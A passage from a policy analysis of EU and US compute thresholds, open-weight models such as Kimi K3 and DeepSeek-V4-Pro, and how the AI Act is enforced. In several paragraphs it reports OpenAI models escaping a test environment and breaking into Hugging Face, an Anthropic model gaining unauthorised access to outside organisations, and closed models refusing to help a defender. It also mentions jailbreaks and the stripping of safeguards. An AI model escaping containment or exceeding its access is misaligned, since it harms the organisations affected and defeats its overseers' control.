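R1 also shows how little extra compute a large improvement can take. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3, and by Epoch's estimates total training compute rose by only 6%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24. (With the one-fifth share for tuning, R1 would be at about 4.1 × 10^24, still far below either line.) R1 scored almost seven points higher than V3, which cut the gap to OpenAI's o1, the best model available when V3 came out, from nearly ten points to three. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), which appeared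 the month after R1, argued that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the belief that ever-larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress at the frontier, and that recent events had undermined this belief.

GPT-5 falls below the American line by Epoch's estimate, but it would be above the line if that estimate were too low by a factor of just over 1.5. OpenAI would be a frontier developer under California's law either way, because it trained GPT-4.5. Moonshot had no model near 10^26 when it released Kimi K2.5, so the state rules would not have applied to the company.

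### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article that compares it with a later Moonshot model. Epoch's estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore implies about 33 trillion training tokens:

(9.7 × 10^24) / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 33 × 10^12

At 34 trillion tokens, the model would cross the European threshold.

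Several ordinary corrections are larger than the 3% gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate and the line. The formula leaves out the extra work of processing long texts, which added about 7% to the total for Llama 3.1 405B. The same correction would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.04 × 10^25, just above the line. Its correction may be smaller, because DeepSeek redesigned the model's attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to one another) so that long texts take less compute. Tuning could add more than 7%. If Epoch's figure covers only pre-training and tuning took a fifth of the total, the model would be at 1.2 × 10^25.

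DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore easily be above the European line, but only DeepSeek has the records to show whether it is. Under its 30% tolerance, the Commission would accept a good-faith estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 even if the true total was 1.26 × 10^25, but not if the developer had left out the compute used for tuning.

There is no direct evidence that the developer was trying to stay under the line, though a total this close to it might suggest so. Such an attempt would have been poorly planned, because pre-training alone used almost all the compute allowed and left no room for tuning.

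Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the missing 3% would have lowered the model's loss by less than half a percent, well within random variation. But it determines whether an open-weight developer with a qualifying licence is subject to the full Article 55 duties. Any fixed threshold has this problem, and it matters more when the models that regulators most want to examine are close to the threshold.

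### Kimi K3 and the newest leaders

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its parameters later that month. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active ones, over three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5. The amount of training text is not public (NVIDIA's page for the model lists it as undisclosed), but the formula gives the number of tokens at which K3 would cross the European threshold:

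10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 × 10^12

K3 would reach 10^25 operations with about 16 trillion training tokens, which is not many for a model of this kind. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, Kimi K2.5 on about twice that, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 33 trillion. If Moonshot used as many tokens for K3 as for Kimi K2.5, pre-training took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. If it used only as many as for K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24, and even a little tuning would have taken the total past 10^25. K3 has therefore very probably crossed that line. To reach 10^26, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total, which seems unlikely.

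The hardware evidence fits this. The Next Web reports that Moonshot had 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba. The best-known Hopper chip, the H100, can do about 990 trillion operations a second, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would take about 15 days to do 10^25 operations and nearly five months to do 10^26. The same number of H20s, a Hopper chip made for the Chinese market with roughly a seventh of the H100's speed, would take about 100 days for 10^25 and well over two years for 10^26. Moonshot may have had more computing power than this, because the US government alleges that it also bought newer Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

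An estimate from launch week could easily have put K3 below the line. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article published before the technical report, gave a guess of 50 billion active parameters, less than half the official number. With Kimi K2.5's token count, that would have given 9.2 × 10^24 operations.

K3 also raises a new question about which training compute to count. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into a single model. Since the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, Moonshot could arguably exclude most of its reinforcement learning compute. This probably makes no difference for K3, whose pre-training alone should exceed the threshold,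 but it could determine whether a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses it.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is very probably above 10^25 too if the company built it from K3, because K3's compute would then count towards its total. To pass 10^26, it would have needed about 8 × 10^25 more operations in the 100 days between the two releases. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running nonstop would have done just under 7 × 10^25 in that time, so K3.1 Pro is probably below the American line unless Moonshot had considerably more hardware.

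Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Epoch estimates that training the company's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations, but it has no figure for the next models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3 would cross the European line if its training took 2.3 times as much compute as GLM-4.7's. A leading developer could plausibly have made that increase by August 2026, but Z.ai may not have.

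Some strong open-weight models are still small enough to stay below the 10^25-operation line. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, which despite its name is not part of Moonshot's Kimi series, came out in November 2026. In its developers' comparison, it ranks first or second among open-weight models on most programming and agentic benchmarks. It has 23.6 billion active parameters, so it would have to be trained on about 71 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

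#### Why Moonshot used more compute

The best open-weight models were below the European threshold in 2025 and at the start of 2026, but by July the leading one, Kimi K3, had very probably crossed it. This weakens the claim that the best open-weight models fall below the threshold.

Moonshot's reasons for building a larger model also support the case for regulating by compute. Moonshot had been one of the most successful developers at catching up with little compute, but it decided that it needed a lot more. According to Neurohive, open developers had kept to around a trillion parameters and relied on better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and Moonshot expected this approach to hit a ceiling. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot thought the gap to the strongest closed models would then keep widening.

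Moonshot had also become more efficient. K3's design and training methods reach a given loss with about 2.5 times fewer operations than K2's, so the old methods would need nearly 5 × 10^25 operations to match what the new ones achieve with 1.9 × 10^25. Moonshot used this gain to build a much stronger model rather than to match its earlier ones with less compute. Heim and Koessler's claim that developers near the frontier need very large amounts of compute therefore holds up better in late 2026 than it did when Kimi K2.5 came out. However, the European threshold did not catch Moonshot's models until about half a year after one of them had nearly matched GPT-5.

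### Over-included models

Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024, so including it under the European threshold would have been right then. By January 2026, it was about 25 points behind GPT-5.2. A model's training compute never goes down, but the frontier keeps rising, so every model above a fixed threshold will, if it stays on the market, eventually fall too far behind to justify including it.

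Meta could correct this through the Act's rebuttal procedure, which would mostly take staff time and testing, and the 25-point deficit would be strong evidence. No developer has to start such a process for a missed model such as Kimi K2.5, so the Commission itself would have to notice the model.

Outscoring an over-included model also doesn't show that a model is one the threshold should have caught. Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model from December 2024, scores two points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a fortieth of the compute. But o1 was already almost 12 points ahead of Phi-4, so both Phi-4 and Llama were well behind the frontier by then. For the same reason, Kimi K2.5's large lead over GPT-4 doesn't prove that the threshold should have caught Kimi K2.5, and is better evidence that GPT-4 no longer belongs above it.

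gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's own open-weight model, seems correctly placed. It came out two days before GPT-5 and scores nine points lower.

### Whether a trailing model is a miss

Even Kimi K2.5 is disputable as a miss, because the Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, GPT-5 was no longer among the very best. GPT-5.2 had appeared in December and scores 153.7, more than five points higher than Kimi K2.5. If only models equal to the best one qualify, leaving out Kimi K2.5 was correct, and leaving out a model that measurably lags the best can never count as a miss.

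On this strict reading, even Kimi K3 might not belong to the class. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, compared with 160 for Claude Fable 5, and estimated that K3 was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Moonshot could cite that gap to rebut the presumption.

But this reading would also exclude most closed models, since all but one or two trail the leader at any time. The Act refers to the most advanced models in the plural, and Erben and colleagues would have a threshold capture the top 10 to 20. On the day Kimi K2.5 was released, at least eight models in Epoch's dataset scored higher, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it ranked about ninth. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have ranked second on its release day, behind only o1. If the class covers a group of this size, both are missed models.

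Whether a model has caught up also depends on which capabilities have to match. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It led a public ranking for web design but scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that none of the 35 benchmarks covered hacking, biology or chemistry, the fields that matter most to a law about systemic risk.

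Moonshot tested K3's hacking ability separately. Neurohive reports that K3 wrote working exploits for 14 of 36 tasks, compared with 8 for GLM-5.2, and found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities across six software projects. In a joint assessment, AISI and CAISI also found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but behind the leading closed models. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. An attacker could still use the 16 new vulnerabilities, even if a closed model would have found more.

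Whether a trailing model counts as a miss therefore depends on the purpose of the duties. If regulators mainly want to learn what the newest models can do, they gain little from a model whose abilities appeared elsewhere half a year earlier. If they want developers to test and secure every model above some level of danger, the law should cover Kimi K2.5 whenever it rightly covers GPT-5, because regulators can't learn from GPT-5's test results how Kimi K2.5 responds to a dangerous request. Article 55 mostly serves the second aim, since it requires each developer to evaluate its own model and reduce its risks. The Act's definition of the class, which shifts as the most advanced models improve, fits the first aim better.

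## What a short lag does to early warning and enforcement

A regulator that tests the leading closed models learns roughly what capabilities anyone will be able to download some months later. This is the main reason to keep strict duties on closed models even when open-weight ones follow closely. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

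The warning is useful only if closed models reach a dangerous capability first and someone outside the company finds out soon enough. So far closed models have come first, at least in hacking, where AISI has consistently found them ahead since 2023. If an open-weight model reached one first, there might be no time to prepare, because governments could usually start testing it only when everyone else could download it. Distillation makes this less likely, since a developer can learn only from a stronger model that already exists.

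Finding out soon enough is harder. The jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 prompted international warnings, and GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview about five months later. Yet in late July the EU's AI Office was still struggling to get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The office had no power to demand access until 2 August, more than three months into that five-month gap.

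Britain therefore got its warning in April even though it had no compute threshold and no law entitling AISI to test models. The EU had a threshold but couldn't get access to one of the most important models. Voluntary access can be enough for an early warning, as long as the company is willing to give it.

A threshold can still help by making the developer give notice early, which under the AI Act means around the start of pre-training. If pre-training takes three months, and tuning and testing take another three, the regulator hears of the model six months before release. With a lag of four months, that is ten months before an open-weight model matches it. The regulator won't learn from the notice what the model will be able to do, but will have time to arrange access and find staff so that testing can begin before release. This works only if the leading models cross the threshold. GPT-5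 probably crossed the European threshold but not the American one.

### What fits into twelve, six or three months

The time left to act on a warning is

Time left = lag − testing delay

Suppose that governments have reliable test results two months after a closed model comes out.

| Lag | Time left | What governments and defenders could plausibly finish |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | Fixes for most known flaws in widely used software; wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA; a short law, if a draft already exists |
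| 6 months | 4 months | Fixes for the most serious flaws; updated screening lists; an executive order |
| 3 months | 1 month | Warnings and a few emergency fixes |

The last column is a rough judgement, but it is consistent with usual practice. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which fits within a four-month lag but not a one-month lag. Users then have to install the fix, and some are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

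Biological defences take much longer. Companies that make DNA to order can update the lists they use to spot dangerous sequences fairly quickly, but developing a vaccine and getting it to millions of people is slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects defence against pandemic-level viruses to take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. A twelve-month lag is too short for that, so an early warning in biology would mainly help a government decide whether to let anyone publish a model with the same abilities.

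New laws are slow too. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half later. In the EU, the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models only two years after the Act entered into force. President Trump's order on voluntary pre-release testing was much faster. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* puts the agencies' deadlines no later than early August. A legislature that starts drafting only after it sees a worrying test result will probably finish too late at any of these lags. It would have to pass the rules in advance, with test results as the trigger.

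A shorter lag makes fast testing more valuable. Cutting the testing delay from two months to one adds a tenth to the time left before open-weight models catch up when the lag is twelve months, but doubles it when the lag is three. Testing alone also achieves less with a three-month lag, because even instant results would leave only about enough time for one round of software fixes.

The number of possible attackers may also jump when the open-weight model arrives, because it is often much cheaper to run. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, using advertised prices to calculate the cost. A task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pair, it cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference.

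### Duties that lose force after publication

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery, so a complete copy fits on one ordinary hard drive. Moonshot can delete the official download, but not the copies other people have made.

Running K3 is harder than storing it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take twenty just to hold the parameters. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, twenty would cost $36 an hour, which is too much for casual use but not for an organised criminal group.

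The strongest safeguards on a closed model lie outside its weights. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, block dangerous requests with separate filters called classifiers, and ban accounts. AISI notes that these measures require control over access, and that users who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. It says licences probably won't help much. For example, people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

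SaferAI's tests suggest that some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

Safeguards on closed models can also fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, while Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people run on their own machines.

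This difference affects most of the duties in Article 55, as well as the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn:

| Duty or power | Closed model after release | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The developer can repeat the tests and act on the results | Anyone can test it, but the results don't change existing copies |
| Monitor use | Covers all customers | Covers only the developer's own service |
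| Report serious incidents | The developer can check its own records | The developer may never hear of the incident |
| Reduce newly found risks | One update reaches every user | Users can keep the old version |
| Protect the weights from theft | Still necessary | No longer useful |
| Withdraw or recall the model | The developer can switch it off | The official download ends, but copies remain |

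Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, the code of practice encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. Meeting the code's duties therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before publication.

The developer should also test the model without the filters it uses on its own service, since other people will run it without them. DeepSeek adopted this rule in a policy it published on 3 December 2026, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

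If the Commission ordered an open-weight model withdrawn, law-abiding companies would probably stop using it, but criminals would not. Amodei makes a similar point about proposals to ban American companies from using Chinese models, arguing that people who want to do harm are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Even law-abiding users would be hard to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compares them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. Models are harder to locate than installed equipment because copies can be anywhere.

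### Whether the duties only hold back closed developers

If open-weight models soon offer the same abilities without safeguards, strict duties on closed developers may achieve little and put them at a disadvantage. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised the concern about disadvantage in August 2026. He said a regulator would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval (Fortune, 2026). He expected this to handicap the United States relative to China, which he thought would not adopt the same constraints.

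The objection gets stronger as the lag gets shorter. Suppose a closed model's safeguards prevent a gang from using it to attack a hospital, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later. The safeguards have then delayed the attack by four months at most. Meanwhile, the closed model's honest customers have put up with mistaken refusals, and now have both that reason and a lower price to switch to the open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance are already driving the adoption of Chinese models.

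If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, safeguards on closed models protect against misuse of whatever abilities have appeared in that time. These are also the abilities defenders have had the least time to prepare for. The safeguards remain useful after open models catch up, because by then the leading developers usually have something better. They can't keep any particular ability away from criminals for long, but they can give defenders some time with each new one.

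Some dangers also arise inside the leading companies before they release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Next Web quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Duties to report incidents and secure test environments are useful however short the lag is, because an equally capable open-weight model would not have prevented this incident or removed the need to report it.

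The objection is more convincing against duties that restrict what customers can do. A 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford, which ComplexDiscovery describes, proposed judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology such as web search. The same test can apply to a closed model. Once people can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a refusal by the closed one prevents much less harm. Test results and incident reports keep more of their value, because governments can use them to prepare for the next open-weight model.

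The burden is also more unequal under some laws than others. Under the AI Act, Kimi K3 should be subject to the same duties as its closed rivals. An open-weight developer can still escape those duties by using less compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, or if the Commission doesn't enforce them. The burden is less equal under the American state laws because they probably don't apply to Moonshot.

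### Reaching developers outside Europe

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A recital lists direct download as one way to do this. Moonshot therefore appears to have placed Kimi K3 on the EU market on 27 July 2026, when it published the weights on Hugging Face. If training took more than 10^25 operations, as it very probably did, Moonshot had to notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU.

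K3 would probably need a representative even if it were below that line. ComplexDiscovery reports that K3's licence requires high-revenue companies to make a separate agreement before they resell access to the model. A licence with such a condition is unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption.

A developer could try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The company would have to document, and perhaps evaluate, a model it did not train, and it might not know how much compute the original developer used.

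Few Chinese developers, if any, seem to have accepted the code of practice. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025, included no Chinese company. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the Commission, states that most of the relevant providers have signed but doesn't name them. A developer that doesn't sign still has all the same duties under the Act.

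#### The first requests for information

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said they went to some developers of the most advanced models. She did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out companies it was already in close contact with.

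The questions covered cybersecurity and physical security, including how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. In separate requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data.

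Two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, became known in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen described the subjects of the requests in much the same way as in August, so these may well be the same requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

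Both companies are American and best known for their closed models. There is no public sign that Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek had to answer the questions on security, although one of them could be among the unnamed recipients. Several of the questions would also reveal little about a model whose weights are already public. For example, Z.ai can describe how it monitors its own service, but not how people use copies of GLM-5.3 elsewhere.

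#### What the Commission can do next

The Commission prefers to settle problems through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it can use its formal powers when those fail. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, Euractiv explains. In September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

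These powers are directed at the developer, so they work best against a company with European customers and offices, for which the maximum fine is a serious threat. Collecting the fine from a Chinese company with neither would be much harder. The Commission would have more influence over a Chinese company that sells access to its models in Europe, or hopes to.

Testing is easier with open-weight models. The AI Office needed Anthropic's cooperation to evaluate Mythos, but it can download Kimi K3 and run it without asking Moonshot. It could then use the results to designate the model, challenge Moonshot's safety report or warn European companies. But if an open-weight model is dangerous, the Commission has no way to remove the copies, whereas it can have a closed model switched off.

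The AI Office would need enough staff to use this advantage. The Next Web reports that the unit evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office also has many developers to watch. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable models and release their weights.

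European companies that use these models could help detect violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its developer for breaking the rules. A company that can't get the documentation it needs for a Chinese model could use this channel, though it may hesitate to draw attention to a model its own product relies on.

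Chinese government decisions could matter more than EU enforcement. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) agree in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has played a substantial role, but warn that it may not continue. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, governments would have longer to prepare, because the best American open-weight models are much further behind the best closed models than the Chinese ones are.

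### The July 2026 letter and the case for release rules

American officials considered blunter measures after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to ComplexDiscovery. The same day, a group of nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

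Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). OpenAI and Google soon signed it too. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

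The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training it themselves, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and outsiders can examine an open model for faults.

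That same month, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents, because leading closed models could not identify it as the victim and refused to process data from the attack. This is evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when closed ones don't. But the developer of a closed model could have solved the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Papadatos thinks the defensive benefits of open models are overstated and opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly.

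Amodei's reply on 27 July was closer to the letter than the dispute suggests. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he expects the opposite in biology. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Models from start-ups and universities that fall below that level would be exempt. (Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.)

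They differ most over what should justify a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused harm, nobody can withdraw it. The lag partly solves this problem, because a government could look for harms from the closed model that reached the same capability a few months earlier. But that model had safeguards. If few people misused it, the safeguards may be the reason, and the government would still know little about what will happen when an equally capable model has none. Tests before release avoid this difficulty if the testers examine the model without its safeguards.

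Amodei admits that the tests would work only if they were global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Özcan and colleagues would also base release on evidence of safety. In their tiered approach, developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions but would restrict access if there were a credible threat of misuse.

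DeepSeek's new policy resembles this proposal in some ways, although no government requires it. It covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the four systemic risks that The Next Web lists from the Commission's guidance, so European rules may already have influenced a Chinese developer. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with those that others have already released:

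| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the committee |

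The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

The comparison with other models also has a weakness. Suppose DeepSeek has a model at L2 for hacking, and Z.ai then publishes a slightly stronger one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval in that area, although its capabilities haven't changed. This is reasonable if the only question is how much danger one more release adds. But if other developers adopted the same rule, one careless release would relax the requirements for all of them.

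## Whether the thresholds should be raised, lowered or made to move

DeepSeek's policy compares each new model with what other developers have already released, so its requirements shift as the field advances. The thresholds in European and American law are fixed numbers. Developers keep making their training runs larger, which calls for raising the thresholds, but they also keep making their methods more efficient, which calls for lowering them.

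As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold every year, including many well behind the frontier. A regulator who wants to examine only the leading models would have to raise the threshold. But as efficiency improves, developers can reach any given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can appear below the threshold, and covering them all would mean lowering it.

Suppose the largest training run so far took 10^26 operations, and a model needs 10^25 operations of training to be able to break into a corporate network without help. A threshold of 10^25 then serves both aims, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest and every model that can carry out the attack. Now suppose that each year the largest run grows fivefold while the training compute needed for the attack falls to a third, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

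| Years later | Threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run | Threshold that still covers every model capable of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 225. A regulator who keeps the original threshold of 10^25 operations has to oversee models trained with as little as 1/250 of the compute of the largest one, and still misses any attack-capable model trained with between 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

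Revising the threshold more often doesn't solve this, because a model trained with more compute can be less capable than one trained with less. Llama 3.1 405B used over six times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and is far less capable, so any compute threshold low enough to catch Kimi K2.5 also catches Llama. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator who lowers the threshold might also have to exempt models developed before a certain date. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 operations for models released since January 2026 would catch Kimi K2.5 but not Llama. But it would also catch a weak new model trained inefficiently with 6 × 10^24 operations, and efficiency gains would soon outdate the threshold.

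### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked down from total AI compute to individual models, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They first estimated how fast the total would grow. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast, based on the supply of chips and the share of them used for AI, gave 3.4-fold. They averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times as much weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

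Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and nearly all the rest went into models 10 to 100 times smaller than it. They assumed that this pattern would roughly continue. Their program draws models at random from each size band until the band's share of compute is used up, and it repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions. One influential assumption is the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest model, because a share of half leaves room for at most two models of that size, while 5% leaves room for twenty.

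The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The second and third columns are running totals, and the last counts only each year's new models.

| End of | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
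| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median forecast has more models crossing the European threshold of 10^25 each year, rising from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The forecast for 10^26 follows almost the same path two years later, with 24 models above it at the end of 2026 compared with 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Raising the EU threshold tenfold would therefore delay the problem by about two years. California and New York, which already use 10^26, can expect about as many models above their threshold by the end of 2028 as Europe has above its own now.

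Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they had built the forecast with data from those same years. For 2024, which they had left out, the median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had counted 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

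By April 2025, Epoch's count had reached 30, including six models from the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have been about 55 at the end of 2025 and would be about 91 at the end of 2026. Both figures are above the medians but inside the intervals. A current count would be less reliable because Epoch has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models released after GPT-5. Erben and colleagues also extrapolated from Epoch's data, but their estimates for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to use in planning an office.

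The totals also differ from the number of models the AI Act covers. They include models that nobody offers in Europe, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, but they leave out modified versions of existing models, for which another company may be responsible. The database omits less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, although this matters less for models near the frontier.

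### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

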